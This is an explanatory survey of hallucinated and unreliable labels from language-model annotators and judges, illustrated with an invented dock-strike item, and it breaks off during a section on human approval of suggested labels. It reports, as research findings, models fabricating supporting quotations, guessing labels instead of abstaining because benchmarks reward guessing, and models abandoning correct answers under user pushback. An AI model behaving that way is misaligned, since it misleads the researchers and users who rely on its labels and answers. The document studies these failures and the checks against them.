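# Hallucinated and unreliable labels from language models: procedural checks and controlled ablation

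## What a model-generated label is and how it can go wrong

A model-generated label is a category that a large language model assigns to a piece of text, such as "protest" for a news story, "dissatisfied" for a survey answer, or "unsafe" for another AI system's reply. Social scientists have long paid trained people to turn prose into categories for statistical analysis, which they call annotation or coding. Researchers now use language models to label stance, topics and political events at a scale that *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes as costly or infeasible by hand. AI developers similarly use model judges, which are language models that score or classify another system's output.

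A model may return a category that nobody defined, or support a label with a quotation that does not exist. People often call all such errors hallucination, but a check that catches one kind can miss another. A small example helps to distinguish them.

### One labelling run

Take an invented news item:

> Dockworkers in Port Ellery walked off the job on Monday over a pay offer. Their union said the strike would last until Friday. The port company declined to comment.

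To count protests reported in the local press, a researcher writes a codebook, a document that defines each label and when it applies. The codebook has three labels.

- PROTEST: three or more people demonstrate in public and in person, without using violence themselves. A strike counts only if a demonstration accompanies it.
- RIOT: a crowd turns violent, or two sizeable groups clash violently.
- OTHER: the item reports an event that meets neither definition.

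If the text gives too little information for any label, the labeller should answer "cannot determine", which counts as an abstention. The definition of PROTEST follows ACLED, a widely used hand-coded dataset on violence and protest. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares ACLED's wording with that of three other projects.

The next component is the prompt. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024), which tested whether small open models follow political-science codebooks, used a typical order: a general instruction, each label with its definition, clarifications and examples, the document, and a reminder to write only the label. A more recent prompt, in *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026), is stricter: it prohibits inventing or renaming codes and requires valid JSON, a machine-readable format of named fields. The labeller consists of the model, its prompt and its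 settings. Changing any of them can change the labels, so naming only the model is an incomplete description of the labeller.

The model then generates text, which can be anything unless the researcher restricts the model's vocabulary. For the dock strike, a good answer would have OTHER in the label field and, if the researcher has asked for evidence, the words "walked off the job on Monday over a pay offer" in the evidence field.

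A short program, the parser, turns that answer into a category and can introduce errors. The parser in *Codebook LLMs* took the first valid label it found in the output. That rule would turn the answer "PROTEST does not apply, since there was no demonstration, so OTHER" into PROTEST. In one actual case, a model wrote COUNTER_PROTEST and the parser recorded PROTEST. Other pipelines ask the model again when an answer does not parse, or normalize the answer. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), 3,418 of 36,998 predictions (about 9%) needed a retry or normalization.

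Last, the category (OTHER) goes into a dataset row with the item number and date. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends logging the prompt, model name, settings and output for each label. Without a log, these details are lost at this step, and a bad label looks the same as a good one in the dataset.

### Five failures on the same item

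The labeller might return LABOUR_STRIKE. This arguably describes the item better than OTHER, but the codebook has no such label, so the item either drops out of the count or gets whatever label the parser assigns. Mistral-7B, one of the models in *Codebook LLMs*, invented a label for a Canadian manifesto pledge on residency for spouses. Human coders had labelled the pledge MINORITY_GROUPS, but the model returned IMMEDIATE_PERMANENT_RESIDENCY_FOR_NEW-SPOUSES_POSITIVE. Invented labels are the easiest failure to catch, because a program can compare each answer with the list of permitted labels.

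A labeller can also return the correct label, OTHER, but support it with a quotation that does not appear in the item, such as "union leaders ruled out a march". How often this happens depends heavily on the set-up. In *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025) had Microsoft's Copilot analyse five published datasets, mostly of interviews, in September 2024 and searched the data for every quotation it gave. On average 58% were fabrications, though the rate varied widely between datasets. The same count gave 15% for the published human analyses, but that figure may be too high, because only 15 of one study's 54 interviews were public and a genuine quotation from the other 39 would have counted as fabricated. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025), a reply to that work, describes a more structured procedure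 in which the model attached a quotation to each code, and all 21 quotations in a sample appeared word for word in the data. *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025) reports a milder form of the problem, in which 27% of one model's "excerpts" were interpretive summaries rather than anything a participant had said.

RIOT would fail in a different way. It is a permitted label and a parser would accept it, but the item contains nothing about violence. A supported label is one that the text justifies, whether or not it is true. RIOT is therefore unsupported here, even if fighting did break out on the docks that week.

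PROTEST is the easiest wrong label to choose. In everyday English a strike over pay is a form of protest, and some codebooks classify it that way too. Of the four projects that Halterman and Keith compared in 2025, ACE (a text-extraction programme) includes strikes, the event scheme CAMEO makes them a subclass of protest, the Crowd Counting Consortium leaves them uncoded for lack of resources, and ACLED excludes them unless a demonstration takes place. These definitions serve different research questions, and none is the correct one. The Port Ellery codebook follows ACLED, so a labeller that answers PROTEST has used the ordinary meaning of the word in place of the researcher's. A new human coder would probably have asked whether strikes count, but a language model usually returns a label without any such question. Halterman and Keith describe this as failing silently, meaning that the label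 looks plausible and nobody learns that the model didn't use the definition, or that there was no proper definition.

Finally, the researcher may run the same prompt twice and get OTHER the first time and PROTEST the second. Models pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical output, because of hardware effects that *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) describes. Some models, including GPT-5, do not let users set the temperature.

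### True, and still invalid

The RIOT case needs more care because the label might be true. *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) distinguishes whether the text supports a label from whether the label is true, two questions that researchers often conflate. The possible answers combine into four cases, and the dock strike can illustrate all of them.

| | True of the world | Not true of the world |
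|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the text** | OTHER, and the strike did pass without a demonstration. Valid and accurate. | OTHER, but the workers also marched and the paper missed it. Valid, though the paper is wrong. |
| **Not supported by the text** | RIOT, and fighting did break out, which the model learned from other sources. A memory shortcut. | RIOT, and there was no fighting. A fabrication. |

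A memory shortcut is a label based on what the model learned in training about a named person or thing. Wang and Song give the sentence "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden". GPT-5.6 Luna was prompted to label the person's occupation using only what the text states or clearly implies, and its output was "entertainment". The label is true of the singer, but nothing in the sentence supports it.

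A true label can still be wrong for a study if the model supplies it from memory instead of from the article. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a newspaper owned by the port company plays down violence on the docks. Fighting breaks out, and the independent paper reports it but the company's paper leaves it out. A labeller that fills the gap from memory assigns RIOT to both papers' stories, which erases the difference the study was meant to detect. Every label is true, so checking them against police records would turn up no errors, but the study needed to measure what each article reported. The distortion is also uneven, since it affects only people and events that the model recognises.

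Validity therefore depends on what the researcher set out to measure. Someone who wants to know whether fighting took place, regardless of what the papers printed, is measuring a different variable. A remembered label might even help there, though it would come without a source that anyone could check. Whether a text supports a label also depends on the codebook. The same strike story supports PROTEST under CAMEO's definition but not under ACLED's. The phrase "clearly implies" also leaves room for dispute, for example over whether a first name supports a gender label. Wang and Song exclude gender from their main measure because a name carries a gender cue whether or not the model recognises the person.

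### Why models answer when they should abstain

If the dock story is cut down to its last sentence, that the port company declined to comment, there is no event to classify and the right answer is "cannot determine". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation of why a model might pick a label anyway. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". If the model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing scores higher whenever *p* is above zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gives partial credit. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests are therefore rewarding guesses.

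Their remedy is to charge for mistakes and to state the charge in the question. If a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a guess has expected score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.9 a mistake costs nine points, and the model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

Besides scoring, their account covers pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model has little basis for predicting them if they appear in its training text once or never. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model at this stage to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

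This is a mathematical argument plus a count of benchmarks. It does not measure how much guessing a change of scoring would remove. The pressure evidently does not always make models guess, since two of the three that Wang and Song tested abstained on occupation, age and country whenever the text gave no information about them. Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. A memory shortcut is usually true, so it would not count as one, although a habit of never leaving a blank would produce both.

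### Scoring the labels

Researchers evaluate a labeller by comparing its output with reference labels, which usually come from trained people. Suppose they have 100 news items with both kinds of label.

| Reference label | Model: PROTEST | Model: RIOT | Model: OTHER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEST | 16 | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| RIOT | 2 | 7 | 1 | 10 |
| OTHER | 14 | 0 | 56 | 70 |

Accuracy is the share of items on which the two agree, which here is (16 + 7 + 56) out of 100, or 79%. It overstates a labeller's performance when one category dominates. In this sample, a program that labelled every item OTHER would score 70% without finding any protests.

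Precision and recall look at one category at a time. Precision for PROTEST is the share of the model's PROTEST labels that the reference labels confirm, 16 of 32, or 0.50. Recall is the share of the reference PROTEST items that the model found, 16 of 20, or 0.80. F1 combines the two,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

and comes to about 0.62. It falls towards the lower of the pair, so a labeller cannot earn a high F1 by shouting PROTEST at everything. Averaging F1 over the three categories equally (macro F1) gives 0.75, and weighting each category by its size (weighted F1) gives 0.80.

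Because of its low precision, the model labels 32% of the items as protests, compared with 20% in the reference labels. Of its 16 false alarms, 14 are labelled OTHER in the reference set. If those 14 are all strikes, the model is probably using the everyday meaning of "protest". They could also be marches that careless coders filed under OTHER, or cases the codebook never settled. Tai and Li's main objection to relying on F1 is that it measures agreement with the reference labels but doesn't identify the source of any disagreement. Reference labels can be unreliable too. Tai and Li cite a codebook on how governments claim credit for EU decisions. After several rounds of training, its original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 (an agreement score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give). Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43, apparently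 because it left out some of the rules the original coders used.

### Reliability and validity

A reliable labeller gives the same result again. A valid one measures the right thing, and construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to capture. The usual test of reliability is to run the labeller twice and compute Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

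where *p*ₒ is the observed share of matching labels and *p*ₑ the share that chance alone would produce. If two runs match on 90% of items and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.8. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* reports about that much, 0.77 to 0.80, for DeepSeek-V4 Pro Thinking at temperatures from 0 to 1. At the maximum of 1.5 both runs collapsed; failures of this kind came mostly from output that was no longer valid JSON.

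A labeller can give highly reliable labels that are completely invalid. If it labels every strike PROTEST on every run, its kappa is 1, but under ACLED's definition it is wrong about every strike without a demonstration. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* suggests running each item several times and taking the majority label. This smooths out random variation, but it also reinforces whichever label the labeller already gives most often, so it can't correct a consistent error. If the labeller answers OTHER for the dock strike 70% of the time, and the runs are independent, the majority of five runs will be OTHER about 84% of the time. If it answers OTHER only 30% of the time, the majority will be OTHER about 16% of the time.

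### Four responses

Researchers disagree about what to do with labels like these. Some would use them as they are, since models already match or beat crowd workers on many tasks. Others rely on procedural checks, accepting the labels once the labeller has followed a prescribed step or reached a set score, such as a valid format, a human review or agreement above a threshold. A third group tolerates errors in individual labels and uses a smaller, hand-labelled sample to correct the estimates built on them. A fourth favours controlled ablation, in which the researcher removes or alters one part of the input, holds the rest fixed and looks at whether the label changes as it should. For example, if the researcher deletes the strike from the Port Ellery story, the label should change from OTHER to "cannot determine".

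## The case for using model labels as they come

The argument for using model labels directly started with a comparison to crowd workers, who are paid per item on platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) used 6,183 tweets and news articles, mostly about content moderation on social media. They gave MTurk workers and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind early ChatGPT, the codebook they had written for their research assistants. The tasks were to decide whether a text was relevant, which of six topics it covered, what stance it took on Section 230 (a US internet law), whether it framed moderation as a problem or a solution, and which of fourteen policy frames it used.

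They measured accuracy against the trained assistants' labels, counting only texts on which two assistants had agreed. The model was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers on average, and it cost less than a third of a cent per label, roughly a thirtieth of the MTurk price. It was also more consistent. Two crowd workers gave the same label 56% of the time, and two assistants did so 79% of the time. Two runs of the model matched 91% of the time at the default temperature and 97% at a lower one.

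Crowd workers were a weak baseline, though. On the relevance tasks the model's accuracy ranged from 59% to 83%, and 59% is poor for a two-way choice. The consistency figures aren't directly comparable either, since two runs of one model are more like one person labelling a tweet twice than two people each labelling it once.

### Models against better-prepared people

Later studies used stronger models and better-prepared people. *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis* (Bermejo, Gago and colleagues, 2025) compared four models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 146 students recruited at a Spanish university. The students read news articles about municipal debt and recorded which municipalities each article named, whether it criticised the local government, and who criticised whom. The models did the same for all 210 articles. On every task, every model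 came closer than the students to the researchers' carefully deliberated labels. The models also did better on the long, difficult articles than the students did on the short, easy ones.

In a study by Törnberg that Bermejo and colleagues cite, GPT-4 identified a politician's party from a single tweet 93.4% of the time, against 86.0% for a majority vote of expert coders. Party membership doesn't depend on how anyone reads the tweet, so a model could beat the experts here, not just match them. However, a model could also score well by remembering the answer from its training data rather than inferring it from the tweet.

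*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. The three authors took one yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts per task. They labelled the texts themselves, using the same codebooks they gave to 13 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the seven tasks where people agreed more, Krippendorff's alpha among the authors averaged 0.61, and alpha between them and each model except the old Mistral-7B ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the average among the authors fell to 0.28, and the range for the same models fell to 0.29 to 0.44.

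The models also disagreed with the authors more often on texts that divided the authors themselves. On the more reliable tasks, the models matched one author about 89% of the time when the other two agreed about a text, and about 66% of the time when those two disagreed. Rewriting one vague codebook raised agreement among the authors from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved as well. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that there is "little empirical basis for preferring attentive human coding on annotation quality alone".

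This is the best evidence for the view, but it has two weaknesses. By design, the human coders did no training and never discussed hard cases, because the models could not have taken part. A properly trained team would probably agree more often than they did. Also, a model that agrees with the coders as often as they agree with each other may still make different errors. Suppose that on hard strike stories each human coder in effect tosses a coin between PROTEST and OTHER. Two coders then agree half the time. A model that always answers PROTEST also agrees with each coder half the time, but it labels twice as many of those stories PROTEST as either coder does.

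High agreement percentages also need careful reading. Hill, Dahil and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research*, compared three model-based labellers with two human analysts on a focus-group transcript, using ten codes and an expert panel's labels as the reference. The models agreed with the panel on 93.5% of decisions, and the analysts agreed with it on 92.7%. But the panel applied its codes in only about 7.8% of the possible places, so a labeller that applied no codes would have scored about 92%. The models found 30% of the codes the panel had applied and the analysts found 34%, so the models did about as well as the analysts, but both groups missed most of the panel's codes.

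Azaad (2026), in *AI-accelerated meta-analysis in psychology*, reports a more convincing 93% for GPT-5 and 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models recoded 60 published studies from three meta-analyses, and kappa with the original codes ranged from 0.75 to 0.96. Azaad reached these figures by leaving out variables that could not be determined from the articles alone and, for one meta-analysis, by clarifying the coding manual after a first round and drawing a new sample. That is reasonable practice, but it means the models reached 93% and 92% with the help of a revised codebook.

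Perhaps the most confident version of the claim comes from Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding*. They had language models summarise party manifestos and score them on six policy dimensions. The scores' correlations with expert surveys typically ran from 0.87 to 0.92, close to the correlation expected between two independent expert surveys. The scores diverged from the surveys on decentralisation, which Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues attribute to parties leaving unpopular positions out of their manifestos. They may well be right, in which case the models' scores were the ones the manifestos supported. But the divergence alone doesn't show whether this or an ordinary labelling error caused it.

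### Errors in the reference labels

Nearly all these comparisons treat human labels as the truth. If 10% of the reference labels are wrong, a perfect labeller will appear to be 90% accurate, and a model can score higher only by reproducing some of the errors. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, measured the effect of label errors on four public datasets whose labels record whether one text is factually consistent with another. They ran four models with four prompts each on 160 items per dataset and averaged the results. Two of the authors then re-labelled the items on which the models and the original label disagreed, without seeing either answer, and discussed any items they had labelled differently from each other. The last column below divides the third by the second.

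| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong | Disagreements the models won |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

Those are large error rates for datasets that other researchers use to rank models. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.83 on the corrected labels. When the models' averaged confidence in a different label exceeded 95%, the original label was wrong more than two-thirds of the time. Across all disagreements, though, the human label was right slightly more than half the time, so a model's disagreement is a good reason to recheck a label rather than overwrite it.

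The design also favours the models. The experts never looked at items where the models and the original label agreed, so errors that both shared stayed in the corrected set, and each correction could only raise the combined models' score. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares two model judges, has a better design because people also re-check a control sample of items that both judges got right. The choice of which disagreements to show can also bias the result. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), an index of how exposed occupations are to AI, warns that its own re-checking exercise used items on which its labels had a visible advantage, so any preference for those labels is not evidence about disagreements in general.

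Emotions and moral judgements are harder, because two people can reasonably choose different labels. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for such cases called Label-in-a-Haystack. The prompt lists labelled examples, including the item the model must label and that item's existing label. It then instructs the model to perform the task, such as recognising emotions. The model could easily copy the existing label, and if that label is at all plausible, seeing it in the prompt should make the model more likely to choose it. If the model still gives a different label, the method flags the existing one as probably unreasonable and offers the model's label as a replacement.

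To check that this works, Chochlakis and colleagues swapped in random labels, which the more capable models copied far less often than the real ones. They then asked six colleagues to judge a sample of tweets. These raters found the original label reasonable in 25 of the 30 cases where GPT-4 had copied it and in 4 of the 30 where it had not. They preferred GPT-4's replacement to the original label in 41 of 56 cases. GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 70B did not reliably separate reasonable labels from unreasonable ones.

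This supports the claim that human labels contain detectable errors, but it counts against using model labels as they come. When GPT-4 labelled tweets without seeing the existing label, the colleagues preferred its answer 28 times and the human label 32 times. The researchers also trained a small classifier on each set of labels for one emotion dataset. It reached an F1 of 0.652 with the original human labels, 0.653 with the corrected ones and only 0.427 with a model's raw predictions. The small gain from correction disappeared when they corrected only the training items (0.642). They warn that the method can be wrong and suggest showing flagged items to the annotator again.

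### Cost, consistency and newer models

Model labels also save money and time. Nahum and colleagues estimate that they cost 100 to 1,000 times less than human ones. Bermejo and colleagues paid between $0.20 and $8.53 per model to label their 210 articles twice. Each model finished within minutes, while collecting the students' answers took about 98 days. At that price, a researcher can label a whole corpus instead of a sample, or relabel it when a definition changes.

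The most accurate labeller is sometimes too expensive to use. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 agreed best with the human labels but was too expensive to run on all the data. Low cost is a good reason to use a model, but hardly a reason to skip checking its labels, since cheap labels leave more money for checking. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), a person verified all the labels from the best model, R1, and the whole process still took about 65% less time than labelling by hand.

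Consistency has a similar limit. Benoit and colleagues reran their analysis after three months and got correlations above 0.95 with the first run, and other models gave similar results. This makes the work easier to replicate, but models can also share a mistake. In one of Azaad's three meta-analyses, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other more than with the human codes (94% against about 90%), and 62% of their disagreements with those codes were common to both. Some of these probably came from ambiguous instructions or human error. Azaad gives the example of an election, which the original authors coded as a "work" context and the models as "non-work". *Who Counts as Exposed?* cautions that agreement among models of one generation may show only how that generation tends to answer.

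The remaining argument is the expectation that each new generation of models will make fewer labeling errors. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, gave 59 models the same prompt and 1,000 invented social media posts, many of them sarcastic, about research papers. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with the reference labels on 79.6% of the balanced half of the posts. The best low-cost models reached 97 to 99% on the full set, at a few dollars per 50,000 posts. Pessimistic results from 2023 are therefore a poor guide to current models. However, Haman kept only posts on which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave the same label, which removed the borderline cases. The 99% therefore mostly measures how well cheaper models matched stronger ones, although one human author also checked for obvious mismatches.

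### A new task, a different model

A researcher with a new corpus needs to know how well one labeller will apply one codebook, and averages over other people's tasks are weak evidence of that. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) tested seven models on 567 descriptions of rituals. Haman, reviewing that work, notes that accuracy fell far short of what dependable automation needs, even for features on which human coders agreed strongly. In *Universal NER v2* (2026), three models marked names of people, places and organisations in many languages, and in Hebrew and Korean they marked 30 to 60% fewer than human annotators did. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had two recent models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, judge AI answers to real clinical questions. Their rankings correlated with those of medical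 specialists at only 0.467 and 0.267, and pooling several models gave a correlation near zero.

The choice of model matters just as much, and reputation is a poor guide. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* describes a test in which models and experts answered the same questions about 24 papers on microbes and cancer. Adding answers from GPT-5 or the much smaller GPT-5 Nano did not change the overall level of agreement among the experts, but adding Gemini 2.5 Pro's lowered it significantly. Yet in Azaad's study, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed almost equally. Newer models do avoid some failures. Two of the three that Wang and Song tested avoided memory shortcuts, but a user would have had no warning that the third did not.

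Published scores may also be too high because of contamination, meaning that a model saw the test items during training. Developers can scrape a dataset directly, but *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that paraphrases, translations and online discussions of the items can leak them too. Contamination is hard to detect in closed models. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026), a study of speech transcription, notes that such models often have safeguards against reproducing training text word for word, which can hide what they have memorised. The study used a new dataset built from unpublished text instead. Many labelling evaluations still reuse old data. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), for example, relies entirely on public benchmark releases.

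How much contamination inflates labelling scores is unclear. Nahum and colleagues argue that contamination would have worked against their main finding, since a model that had memorised a dataset would repeat its wrong labels instead of exposing them. Gilardi and colleagues tested for memorisation by adding new tweets from January 2023. Accuracy on content-moderation relevance was 59% on these tweets and 70% on the older ones. They attribute the drop to a prompt that had no examples of tweets about individual account suspensions, which is plausible, but memorisation of the older tweets could produce the same drop.

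Even Nakamura and colleagues, whose results favour the models most, recommend testing the labels before using them. They advise having several people label a small sample and dropping any model that agrees with these people much less than they agree with each other.

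## The case for procedural checks, and what they cannot show

The test that Nakamura and colleagues recommend is a procedural check, in which the researcher accepts the labeller's labels if they reach a set level of agreement with people's. Researchers also check the format of the answers, ask a person or a second model to approve them, or try to rebuild the text from its label. Most of these checks take little effort, and skipping them is hard to defend. But labels can pass a check without being right, and what a pass shows depends on the check.

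### Format checks and label counts

A format check compares each answer with the codebook's list of labels. In the Port Ellery example it would reject LABOUR_STRIKE, just as a range check would reject a score of 7 on a five-point scale. If the labeller also returns a quotation as evidence, a program can search the article for it, which would show that "union leaders ruled out a march" does not appear there. Passing both checks shows that the label is in the codebook and the quotation is in the article. The label PROTEST, with the quotation "walked off the job on Monday over a pay offer", would pass because neither check tests whether the quotation supports the label.

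Counting the labels takes almost no effort and can expose errors that a format check misses. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, studied how often small models give up a correct answer when a user pushes back. A model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, marked each answer CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. All 200 verdicts recorded in the first run were permitted labels, so a format check would have passed them. But 190 were CORRECT, 10 were RETRACTED and none were INCORRECT or UNCLEAR, which put the small model's initial accuracy on trivia questions at 100%. The researchers knew this was impossible because they had read transcripts containing wrong answers. Their parser looked for the string CORRECT first, and INCORRECT contains that string, so the parser recorded every INCORRECT as CORRECT.

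The bug showed up in the count only because zero was impossible. If the parser had misread a third of the INCORRECT verdicts, the totals would have looked believable. A similar problem occurred elsewhere in the same study, where grading by string match counts "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" as correct if the answer is Mars, although the model has just abandoned that answer. Compared with the model judge, this method understated how often the two models gave in by about 18 and 24 percentage points, but the totals looked normal. Label counts therefore help most when the researcher knows something about the answer in advance. For example, if some articles in a corpus describe no event, a run with no abstentions must contain errors.

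### Agreement with a hand-labelled sample

The most common check compares the model's labels with people's labels on a sample of texts. Cohen's kappa, used earlier to compare two runs of one labeller, is useful here too, because it discounts the matches that chance would produce. Take the 100 news items scored earlier, on which the model and the reference labels agreed 79 times. The reference labels were 20% PROTEST, 10% RIOT and 70% OTHER, and the model's were 32%, 8% and 60%. Multiplying the two shares for each label and adding the results gives the agreement that chance would produce:

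$$p_e = (0.20 \times 0.32) + (0.10 \times 0.08) + (0.70 \times 0.60) = 0.492$$

$$\kappa = \frac{0.79 - 0.492}{1 - 0.492} \approx 0.59$$

The labeller achieved about 59% of the agreement possible beyond chance. Correcting for chance can lower an agreement score considerably. If a model and a person agree on 180 of 200 texts and both use two labels equally often, kappa is 0.80. If both use one of the labels for only 10% of texts, the same 180 matches give a kappa of 0.44.

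Like F1, kappa doesn't depend on what the mistaken texts have in common, so somebody still has to read them.

The strongest evidence that researchers need this check comes from *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*, in which Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023) used GPT-4 to redo 27 labelling tasks from recent social science articles. The tasks drew on 11 datasets that were not openly available, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The median accuracy was 0.85 and the median F1 was 0.71, but in nine tasks either precision or recall was below 0.5. In those tasks the model missed more than half of the true cases, or most of the cases it reported were false, or both. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have missed much of this, because accuracy never fell below 0.67, while the lowest F1 was 0.06. A good result on a similar task would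 not have been a reliable guide either, since F1 was 0.26 on one task and 0.81 on another that used the same dataset.

These results are for a 2023 model, and current models would very likely fail fewer of the tasks. The argument for checks depends less on which model is used. Pangakis and colleagues point out that people can write ambiguous instructions for any model, however capable, and a researcher can't tell from the labels alone whether the model has failed a task.

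Their workflow is a sensible template. At least two subject experts and the model label the same texts from the same codebook. The researcher compares the labels on part of the sample, revises the codebook where the model went wrong, and then measures performance on texts that were not used for the revision. Scores on the texts that were used would be too high, because the researcher fitted the codebook to them. One round of revision usually brought modest gains in accuracy, although recall fell more often than it rose.

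Pangakis and colleagues also labelled each text at least seven times at a temperature of 0.6. All the runs agreed on 85% of texts, and accuracy on those texts was 19 percentage points higher than on the rest. Inconsistency is therefore a useful flag for human review, although a consistent label can still be invalid.

### What a sample of 200 can miss

Suppose a researcher labels 200 random articles by hand and the model's labels match on 180 of them. The 95% confidence interval for agreement across the whole corpus is about 85% to 93%. In a corpus of 100,000 articles, that means about 7,000 to 15,000 disagreements. This is a valid estimate of average agreement, and it is good enough for many purposes.

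It is a poor guide to rare kinds of article. Suppose that 2% of the corpus is silent on the question, like the dock story cut down to its last sentence, and that the model invents a label for 17% of those articles when it should abstain. These errors make up 0.02 × 0.17 = 0.34% of the corpus. The chance that a random sample of 200 contains none of them is

$$(1 - 0.0034)^{200} \approx 0.51.$$

About half of the researchers who ran this check would see no invented label, although the full corpus would contain about 340. Pangakis and colleagues advise labelling 250 to 1,250 texts, and more if the category is very rare. The chance of seeing no invented label is still 43% with 250 texts, but about 1% with 1,250. Even then, the researcher might see one or two among a hundred other disagreements and dismiss them as noise.

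An error rate of 0.34% will rarely change an overall average, but it can matter if the silent texts cluster, for example because one group of survey respondents tends to skip a question. A larger random sample is an inefficient way to find such errors. If the researcher instead picked 50 articles because they were silent, the model would invent a label for about eight of them, and the chance of seeing no invented labels would be below one in 10,000.

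### Is the model as good as another coder?

A researcher with an agreement score must still decide whether a value such as 0.59 is high enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) replaces that judgement with a test of whether the model matches a group of human coders about as well as a member of the group does. The test needs at least three human coders and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

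1. Leave out one coder. For each item, work out what share of the remaining coders the model agrees with, and do the same for the coder who was left out.
2. Calculate how often the model's share is at least as high as the coder's, and how often the coder's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's figure is significantly higher than the coder's figure minus an allowance, ε, which reflects the cost of hiring people. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled coders and 0.1 for crowd workers.
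4. Repeat this for every coder, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

If two coders and the model label the dock strike OTHER and a third coder labels it PROTEST, the model wins against the third coder and ties with the other two.

The allowance makes the test more lenient than its name suggests. Suppose that on 100 items the model does at least as well as an expert 85% of the time, and the expert does at least as well as the model 90% of the time. The expert is slightly better, but with ε at 0.2 the model easily wins the comparison. That may be a reasonable trade for a labeller that costs almost nothing, as long as readers know that a pass means only that the model is not much worse than the expert.

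Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one form of prompt. Results also differed within datasets. On images of skin lesions, every model that could process images passed on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the idea to projects in which different people labelled different items. It replaces one human label with the model's in randomly drawn panels and tests whether agreement within the panel falls. Models passed in about half of the set-ups, depending mainly on the task, so models newer than GPT-4 still need to be checked on each task.

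Both tests are limited by the standard they use. Calderon and colleagues prove that on a task with fixed categories, the ideal labeller under their test always gives the coders' majority label. If most of the coders forgot that the codebook excludes strikes, a model that made the same mistake would score higher than one that followed the codebook. A pass therefore shows that the model can stand in for these coders, whatever mistakes they make. The test may still help the researcher notice an unclear codebook, because a model is unlikely to pass when the coders disagree a lot.

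### Human approval of suggested labels

Many projects save time by showing people the model's label and asking them to correct it. Whether this is a real check depends on how freely people disagree with the label. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 crowd workers. In the main task, workers applied a 20-label codebook to 200 excerpts from community conversations about Covid-19 in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some saw no suggestions, and others saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

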